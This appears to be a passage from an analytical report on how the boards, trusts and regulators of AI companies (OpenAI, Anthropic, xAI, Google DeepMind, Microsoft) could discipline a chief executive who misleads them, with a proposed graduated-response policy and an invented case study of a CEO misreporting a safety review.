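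The directors' own business interests could also make it harder for them to discipline Altman for his outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a "pattern of self-dealing". It cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which it says Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares, and a partnership with Sierra, a company that Taylor runs. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Such interests are not misconduct if the board knows about them and properly approves the deals, and Taylor has publicly backed Altman. But to restrict Altman's outside interests, some directors would have to judge arrangements similar to their own.

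Investors could also threaten to remove directors who stood up to him. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors of the business, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of them in any twelve months. The Foundation owns 26% of the equity, so if it voted against the removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes. Investors might be that united, as OpenAI's employees were in 2023. They could then remove three of the nine directors, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

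OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Its critics want it to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the listing. The business can't reduce those powers without the Foundation's written approval, so the Foundation's directors would have to agree to any reduction.

### Anthropic: four seats for the Trust, or three and a half?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Its seven founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that this percentage stays the same even if the company issues more ordinary shares. Public investors share the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy, as Financial Express explains in *Anthropic IPO*.

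The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no right to dividends and generally no vote on anything else.

The Trust has no direct power over Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even after it had gained its full powers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same in the prospectus. If the trustees distrusted Amodei, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors with others who could vote to restrict him, but everyone in the company would see this coming.

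The Trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. Stokel-Walker counts four of the seven directors as the Trust's, but the Trust elects only three of them outright, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust Amid Profitability*, a summary of a CTV News report. Other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can take up or lose that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. thezvi, describing the share classes, likewise calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

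Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She also chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister. As a committee member, she helps decide who may hold the seat that could settle a vote about him. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters. Its filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

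If the board voted on putting Dario Amodei on leave, with the three founder-elected directors opposed and the Trust's three in favor, the seventh director would decide. If both Amodeis stayed out of the vote because of their interest in the outcome, the Trust's three directors would be a majority of the remaining five. A special committee could also decide without the Amodeis, but the full board would have to create it first, so the dispute over who may vote would arise then. The seventh director has some protection, since neither the Trust nor the founders, acting alone, can remove that person.

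### Amodei has one vote in seven

The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share, and each has one vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’ to promote public*, another Reuters report, contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Four founders could use the share against Amodei by electing directors willing to restrain him. If his sister sided with him, four of the other five would have to agree.

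That is a real check, but it depends on close colleagues. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and were still united more than five years later. They are well placed to notice if Amodei misleads people, but may be very reluctant to act on it.

The founders' voting rights could affect the choice between leave and dismissal. Only a "continuing" founder has a vote on the special share, according to Financial Express. If a dismissed chief executive no longer counted as continuing, he would lose his vote. On leave, he would keep it and could use it against the directors who had imposed the leave. Whether a dismissed founder still counts as continuing depends on how the founders' agreement defines the word.

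Anthropic's employees may also have a formal say. Those who are not founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain matters roughly in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 with a letter threatening to leave, and some of Anthropic's staff could do part of that through the company's voting rules.

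### Can anyone take away the Trust's powers?

Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. But if the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the trustees have to consider how both would react before they confront Amodei. A trustee who thinks the Trust might lose its powers in a confrontation could decide to save them for a worse breach, which is how directors come to tolerate one breach after another.

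The rules were different before the listing. AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted a clause with thresholds of 75% of the votes of certain preferred shares or 85% of the company's general voting power, excluding the Trust's share. It found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of the arrangement. A version of the post on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, interpreted the Trust's share as permanent unless the Trust itself gave it up, and said this "seems crazy". The new share classes have replaced that system, but even a careful outsider had found it hard to work out who could overrule whom.

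The Trust should become stronger as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share will end, and the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Reuters notes that most large American companies have instead moved towards electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. A director who has just restricted a popular chief executive is better protected with two years left in their term.

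Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first ones. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point. thezvi gives the harshest assessment, calling the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. A body that understands governance may be what is needed to deal with a chief executive who misleads the directors, but it would be less help in judging whether he was right that a test was unnecessary.

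### No lesser measures in Anthropic's published rules

Published accounts of the prospectus describe who elects and removes directors, but none describes a scale of measures short of removal for a chief executive, or a power for the Trust to order an investigation. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The board's lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. These three would be obvious people to start an inquiry, but nothing Anthropic is known to have published obliges them to.

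It is also unclear which decisions the board could take back from Amodei. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that a decision to release a powerful but dangerous model go to the board. If management makes that decision now, the directors could reserve it for themselves by resolution, as OpenAI's directors could. They would need four of the seven votes.

Financial penalties would have little effect on Amodei. He held about 245 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, so losing a bonus would barely change his wealth, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs. The company's listing subjects it to the federal clawback rule, but only misstated accounts trigger that rule.

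Public shareholders can do very little about Amodei directly. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the prospectus warns the structure could make it harder to remove directors by a shareholder vote. If a director angers investors by restraining Amodei, the same feature protects that director, as long as the founders or the Trust still support them.

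### Zuckerberg, Musk and the heads of two units

Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, where he is both chair and chief executive. Meta's directors could in theory order a review of his conduct or take a decision away from him, though he could then vote them out. Outside investors helped push Travis Kalanick out of Uber, but they cannot outvote someone who holds a majority.

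Shareholders have tried persuasion at Meta without much success. Reuters reports that activists raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years and that the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The settlement does not establish that Zuckerberg did anything wrong, but it shows that when nobody inside a company can insist on a change, all the shareholders pay, not only the leader.

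Musk's position at SpaceX, which owns xAI, is much the same. At Tesla, the one formal limit that held against him was the requirement that his tweets be approved, and that came from a regulator and a court. SpaceX's board is unlikely to do better, because he can replace it. If he put somebody else in charge of xAI, that person would be easy to discipline, but only Musk could do it.

The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have far less protection. Within a week, their parent companies can question them, bring in auditors and move release decisions to another executive, all without a board vote. A parent company can also escalate gradually, because everyone knows it could dismiss the person and carry on. DeepMind is not incorporated in Delaware, as AI Lab Watch points out, so local employment law may affect how Alphabet proceeds. The main risk is that valued researchers follow the head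 of the unit to a competitor.

But the person with the power to discipline a unit head also sets the unit's commercial targets. If Alphabet's chief executive wants a model out by spring, he may be content with a unit head who cuts the tests short. Neither parent company has a mission guardian that could object. The board would then have to restrain the chief executive, which is harder at Alphabet than at Microsoft. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held a majority of its votes, so its board needs their support to act. Microsoft has no such shareholder, so its chief executive is more exposed to ordinary board discipline than any other top leader discussed here.

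### Which outside bodies can reach a leader?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and others reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures check a company's safety practice. An auditor might discover that a chief executive had misdescribed a test, and the committee would be a natural place to report it, but the directors would still have to decide what to do about the executive. If they did nothing, nobody could take them to court for breaking the accord.

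Illinois's audit law also concerns a company's safety practice. It binds a company more firmly than a promise does. An audit can give directors evidence that does not come from the chief executive, but it gives nobody the power to restrict or dismiss a leader.

California can penalize OpenAI under SB 53 if the company fails to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain considers that document weaker than the older Preparedness Framework because it applies mostly to models released to the public and leaves out a commitment to stop further development at the most dangerous capability levels. The company would pay any penalty, and a chief executive who caused the breach would lose nothing unless the board then deducted it from his pay.

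Government investigations can involve a leader more directly, depending on their subject. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards. These inquiries concern what the companies did, but they could uncover a message showing what a chief executive knew.

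The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into Altman personally, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into his business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. The committee can expose facts and embarrass people, but it cannot remove anyone from their job. The SEC can go further if it finds a breach of securities law. It made Musk give up the chair at Tesla, though he remained chief executive. Neither the committee nor the SEC has made a finding against Altman.

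Whether the SEC can act on a false statement depends heavily on who heard it. If Amodei told Anthropic's new shareholders that a model had passed tests it had failed, and the claim was important to investors, the SEC could sue him. If he told only the directors, they would normally decide what to do about it.

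## How could an AI company write graduated responses into its rules?

A company should write graduated responses into its rules before anyone suspects its chief executive of anything, when the directors don't yet have to take sides. Most proposals by researchers for strengthening oversight inside AI companies concern the safety of models, and they give a board little guidance on how to respond to a chief executive who misleads it.

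### What existing proposals leave out

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies to name a person responsible for each important decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The record would also name anyone who overrode a warning. An internal supervisor whom the chief executive could not dismiss would have the power to halt certain actions, such as the release of a model above a stated level of capability. Unresolved concerns would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The paper calls an untested power to halt actions "a claim, not a fact", so the company would also have to say whether anyone had ever used or tested it.

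Such records would make it much harder for a chief executive to claim that nobody had mentioned a failed test. But Rosenbacke and colleagues say little about what should then happen to the chief executive. They mention sanctions "where warranted" but don't specify which ones or who would impose them. They support the design mainly by analogy with fifty older mechanisms, such as juries and flight recorders, rather than with trials in AI companies. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

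*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) identified a weakness in OpenAI's rules at the time. The directors relied on the company's Safety Advisory Group to warn them about dangerous models, but the chief executive chose the group's members. Caputo's remedy is modeled on agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which has its own income from government securities and leaders who serve staggered 14-year terms. He proposes protecting safety staff from dismissal, requiring the board to approve their appointments, and paying for their work from a separate fund. He accepts that this would cause friction and use money that could go elsewhere. These changes should help bad news reach the directors, but he doesn't discuss how they should treat a leader who tried to suppress it.

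An ethics board is a group, separate from the directors, that reviews a company's decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, explains that an outside ethics board can bind a company only by contract. If the company ignores a decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. An internal ethics board has even less legal power, and senior managers can disband it. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The paper suggests that an ethics board could pass whistleblowers' reports to the directors, but it includes no measures against a chief executive.

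In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, Helen Toner asks AI companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. Both measures would give directors better information, but directors could still fail to act on it.

### Triggers and evidence

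Directors should be able to recognise a trigger without the chief executive's help. Five events would cover most of the conduct that matters:

- A document or first-hand account contradicts what the leader told the board about safety, money or personal interests.
- The leader turns out to have an undisclosed stake in a supplier, customer or investment target.
- The leader releases a model or overrides a safeguard without the required approval.
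- Somebody who raised a concern loses a job, pay or responsibilities.
- The leader misses a deadline for answering the board's questions.

Each of these triggers would require the responsible directors to meet and make a decision, but would not set the penalty. Delaware directors can't follow a bylaw that would force them to breach their duties to the company, so a court might strike down an automatic punishment. Missed revenue targets and arguments over strategy would not be triggers.

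A good outcome should not excuse a leader's misconduct. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against critics. A chief executive who hid a failed test would fail that review even if the model later proved harmless.

The rules should require stronger evidence for more severe responses. One credible document or first-hand witness would be enough for written questions or a restriction of up to 30 days. A reprimand, a lost bonus or a longer restriction would require an independent finding that the breach more likely than not happened. Before cancelling several years' pay, the directors should require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard that American courts use in some civil cases.

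### Who decides, and could they go too far?

A standing committee of three directors could decide every response except dismissal. None of them should have worked for the company or have business ties to its leader, and a fourth director should be ready to replace anyone with a conflict of interest. If the company has a mission guardian, the guardian could choose two of the three.

The committee's procedure affects whether it can act. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or required majority can bias a body towards inaction, and that a body will respond badly to emergencies if it can hold emergency meetings only at the company's request. The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, require eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting. A conduct committee needs to be able to meet within a day. Any member, the head of internal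 audit or the mission guardian should be able to call a meeting, and two members should be enough to decide.

Giving a mission guardian this much influence risks overreach. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe guardians who can override investors as "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who would choose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee.

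Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. The guardians had therefore harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think OpenAI's directors caused it too in 2023, because the attempt to dismiss Altman endangered the company and its most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

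Only two companies have had guardians whom investors could not remove, which is too few to show a pattern, though the cases are still a warning. Neither company gave its guardians a graduated policy. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was about where to sell ice cream, which would not trigger a response under the policy described here. OpenAI's directors chose the most drastic measure available, and a guardian with milder options has less reason to do that. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

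But a guardian could still present a disagreement over strategy as a complaint about candour. To prevent this, the guardian should be able to convene the committee and see its records, but not impose a response itself. The leader should also be able to appeal to an outside arbitrator, such as a retired judge, who would decide within ten days whether a trigger had occurred and whether the committee had followed the rules. Any restriction would stay in force during the appeal.

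Fried and Reiter say that investors can reduce the risk with a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of them dismiss the guardians. Anthropic's investors had one before its stock market listing. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. A company could compromise by letting investors replace the guardians only when no case is open. Otherwise a chief executive under investigation could lobby investors to dismiss the guardians who had asked for the investigation.

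Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies help society much, because competitors will take the business that those companies turn down. That argument is stronger for decisions to forgo a product than for decisions about conduct, because a company loses little business by requiring its chief executive to tell the directors the truth.

### Responses, deadlines and escalation

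The policy should list the available responses: written questions, an independent review, recusal, reserved powers, an outside monitor, a reprimand, a cut or clawback of pay, loss of the chair and temporary leave. The committee could impose any of these, alone or together. Removal would be the last resort. The full board would decide it by simple majority after hearing the leader's answer, and the leader would not vote.

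Having several mild measures available can give reluctant directors an excuse for delay, because they can always send another letter. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concern for years. It never used its most severe power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The policy should let the committee start with any response the facts justify, including placing the leader on leave. It should also state that the leader has no right to a milder step first. Otherwise, a dismissed chief executive could sue on the grounds that the board had not reprimanded them first.

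Deadlines help too. The leader would have five working days to answer written questions. A restriction imposed before the facts were known would last 30 days, and the committee could renew it once by a recorded vote. Leave would last at most 60 days, and the committee would have to choose its response within ten working days of receiving the investigators' findings. If the committee missed a deadline, it would have to explain why in writing to the mission guardian. Similarly, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor in their proposal to record decisions not to act, so that someone else can review them.

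If the leader missed a deadline, the committee would have to impose a restriction or explain why not. If there were evidence that the leader had pressured a witness or tampered with records, the committee would have to consider within a day whether to place the leader on leave. After a second proven breach within three years, the full board would have to vote on removal. A leader who disclosed a breach before anyone else found it would receive a lighter penalty.

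These rules cannot make directors stand up to the chief executive. A committee that wants to protect the chief executive can write a plausible excuse each time it misses a deadline. But the excuses would all be kept in one file, and a guardian who read three in a row could replace the people who wrote them.

The committee should also say in its decision how the leader can regain a power, what evidence would prove it and who would check.

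### Witnesses and disclosure

From the day a case opens until two years after it closes, nobody should be able to dismiss a witness, demote them or cut their pay without the committee's consent. The same protection should cover employees who have raised a safety concern with a director.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 allege retaliation, which the company denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Under a consent rule, directors would have examined the company's evidence before the dismissals, without assuming that the employees were right. If the company feared a leak, it could suspend an employee's access to its systems the same day, and the committee would have five working days to approve or refuse the dismissal.

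The rules should require the company to tell the mission guardian about every case within two days, and to tell employees immediately about any restriction that changes whose instructions they follow. The company could also publish an annual count of cases and responses, and a summary that names the leader whenever the leader goes on leave or loses the chair. Listed American companies must already report a chief executive's departure within four business days.

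The committee could keep minor reprimands private, as the British adviser does with ministers' small admissions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar division for their decision records. The public would see that a record exists and who decided, while the supervisor would keep the evidence and the names of those who objected.

### Which document should contain each part?

How hard a rule is to change depends on which document contains it. A Delaware board can repeal its own resolution at any meeting. Shareholders can always amend the bylaws, and most certificates of incorporation let the board amend them too. Amending the certificate generally requires a board vote and a majority of the voting shares, and the certificate can also require the consent of a particular class of stock. An employment contract normally changes only if both sides agree.

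| Part of the policy | Document | Who could later repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's existence and its power to act without the full board | Certificate of incorporation (charter) | The board and shareholders together, and the mission guardian if its shares carry a veto |
| Triggers, the list of responses, escalation and the vote on removal | Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board |
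| The committee's budget, protection of witnesses, and disclosure | Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board |
| Standards of evidence, deadlines, and conditions for restoring powers | Committee mandate | The board |
| The leader's consent to leave, lost powers and lost pay | Employment contract and terms of share awards | The company and the leader together |

Many executives' employment contracts let them resign with severance pay for "good reason" if the company substantially reduces their duties. Unless the contract makes an exception, a chief executive who lost the power to approve releases might be able to leave with several million dollars. The contract should therefore say that measures taken under the policy do not count as "good reason". It should also require a dismissed chief executive to resign as a director, and let only the committee agree to changes in these clauses, since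 a board friendly to the chief executive might waive them.

A founder with a majority of the votes could undo much of this. Unless the certificate forbids it, Delaware shareholders with enough votes can act by written consent, without holding a meeting. If the directors did not serve staggered terms, the founder could remove the committee's members the same day they restricted him. If the certificate required a meeting, Delaware law would give them at least ten days' notice.

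Courts sometimes stop a controlling shareholder from weakening a company's board. Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper company Hollinger International, adopted bylaws that weakened its board after the directors moved against him. His side argued that a controlling shareholder had the right to do this. In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that the statute allowed the bylaws but struck them down because their purpose was inequitable. Another board can't count on the same result, and it would have to spend weeks in court.

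The strongest protection is a clause in the certificate that lets the mission guardian veto any repeal, together with a rule that no repeal affects a case already open. The founder has to agree to this, and is most likely to agree when he needs something, such as a large investment. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make outside supervision a condition of doing business. These parties could also require this policy, and keep the right to withdraw if the company repealed it.

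If the founder refuses a veto, the policy can only slow him down. The directors would have time to secure the evidence and tell investors what they had found, but he could still replace them.

### A false report about a safety review

Suppose Lindgate, an invented AI company, has adopted this policy. Its chief executive is one of its nine directors and owns a fifth of the voting shares. On 2 March 2027 she tells the board that a new model has passed its safety review and will go on sale on 30 March. On 9 March the head of internal audit checks the records, as he does before every release. The model failed two of its 12 tests, and the reviewers refused to sign. He sends the documents to the committee that afternoon.

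The committee meets the next morning. The documents contradict what the chief executive told the board, which counts as a trigger and is enough evidence for a short restriction. Outside lawyers first copy the relevant records. The committee then takes over approving releases for 30 days and sends her written questions to answer by 17 March. It tells her that it has reached no conclusion and will lift the restriction at once if she can show that the model passed a later review. The safety team separately decides what to do about the model.

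Suppose first that she cooperates. On 12 March she admits that the head of research told her about the failures on 26 February. She expected the model to pass when the team repeated the tests, so she told the board what she thought would soon be true. She hands over all her messages, including one that makes her look worse. The lawyers interview 14 people but have not finished by 9 April, so the committee renews the restriction that day.

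On 16 April the lawyers report that she knowingly gave the board false information but pressured nobody and altered no records. On 22 April the committee reprimands her in writing, cancels her bonus for the year and keeps control of releases for six months. During that time she submits four reports on minor updates, and the auditor finds that each matches the test records. On 22 October she regains the power to approve minor updates. She can regain her other powers over releases after another six months on the same condition.

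Some directors might reasonably want to dismiss her anyway, because she lied about safety. She also confessed only after the committee had the documents, so her confession deserves less credit than a correction before 9 March would have. But the directors now have her messages, a clear finding and control over releases, and they can dismiss her later if she lies again.

Now suppose she obstructs the inquiry. On 12 March she calls the failures a technicality and leaves most of the questions unanswered. On 15 March an engineer shows the auditor a message in which she asked the engineer to mark the review as passed. The committee does not have to wait for the 17 March deadline. That evening it puts her on paid leave, suspends her accounts and appoints the chief operating officer, whom the board had already chosen as interim successor. The next morning the chair tells employees that the committee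 is investigating a false report to the board and will decide by 14 May.

She calls investors, and 300 employees sign a letter demanding her return. Her allies want the engineer dismissed, but the committee refuses to consent. On 29 April the lawyers report that she knew about the failures and tried to change the record. She has until 4 May to respond. On 5 May the other eight directors vote six to two to dismiss her, and her contract requires her to leave the board too. She keeps her shares, but they are not enough to reverse the decision.

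Her original lie is the same in both versions, but the results differ because she reacts differently to the inquiry. Both versions depend on one routine check. If the auditor had accepted her summary, Lindgate would have released the model on 30 March, and the committee would have had nothing to investigate.

### What must be ready before the first case?

The committee's members need protection from the person they may have to judge. A mission guardian could appoint them for staggered terms, and shareholders would then normally need cause to remove them early. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company remove ethics board members only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never for the substance of their decisions. The same rule would suit a conduct committee. The company should also promise to pay its members' legal costs if the leader or investors sue them.

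Directors need their own lawyer, hired in advance, and a fixed annual budget that management can't reduce. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's allegation that a company lawyer tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic after the attempt to dismiss Altman. A lawyer's warning can feel like intimidation and still be sound advice, and a director with a separate lawyer can ask whether the warning is sound.

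The members should also meet safety and finance staff every month, without the chief executive. As Caputo argues about OpenAI's advisory group, staff may be reluctant to contradict a chief executive who appoints them and can dismiss them. The committee should therefore approve the appointment and dismissal of the heads of safety and internal audit.

A board can't credibly threaten to put its chief executive on leave unless somebody else is ready to run the company. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) described this problem in January. In May, 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Happens to Nvidia If Jensen Huang Steps Down?* (2026) found no formal succession plan in the chipmaker's public filings. On 11 November, Fortune reported that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and that Nvidia had named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as his interim replacement.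 Huang had earlier admitted to an affair. An article listed that day on Fortune's *Jensen Huang* page had discussed why the directors might let him "stay, with less" instead of firing him.

Nvidia named an interim chief executive at once, so it may have had a private succession plan. But according to Fortune, its market value had fallen by $450 billion since Huang's admission. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the scandal from that of doubts about his successor. Either way, a board considering leave faces much the same problem, because investors who see no successor will probably treat even a short absence as a crisis.

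The interim successor should agree in writing to serve while the chief executive is on leave. The board should review its choice every year and test it, for example by having that person run the company for two weeks while the chief executive is on holiday. The agreement could also rule out a permanent appointment for a year, so that the successor gains less from the chief executive's dismissal.

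Employees are less likely to revolt if an upcoming sale of their shares doesn't depend on the leader's return, as it seemed to at OpenAI in 2023. A private company could have an outside trustee run such sales on fixed dates, whoever is chief executive. Buyers would have to give up any right to withdraw if the leader left, so they would probably pay somewhat less.

A stock market listing solves part of the problem. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Zvi noted the listing that day in *AI #195*, along with Nvidia's search for a new chief executive. Once any restrictions on selling have ended, employees of a listed company can sell shares without waiting for management to organise a sale. But a company can guarantee only the date of a sale, not the share price, which can still fall when a leader goes, as Nvidia's employees have just seen.
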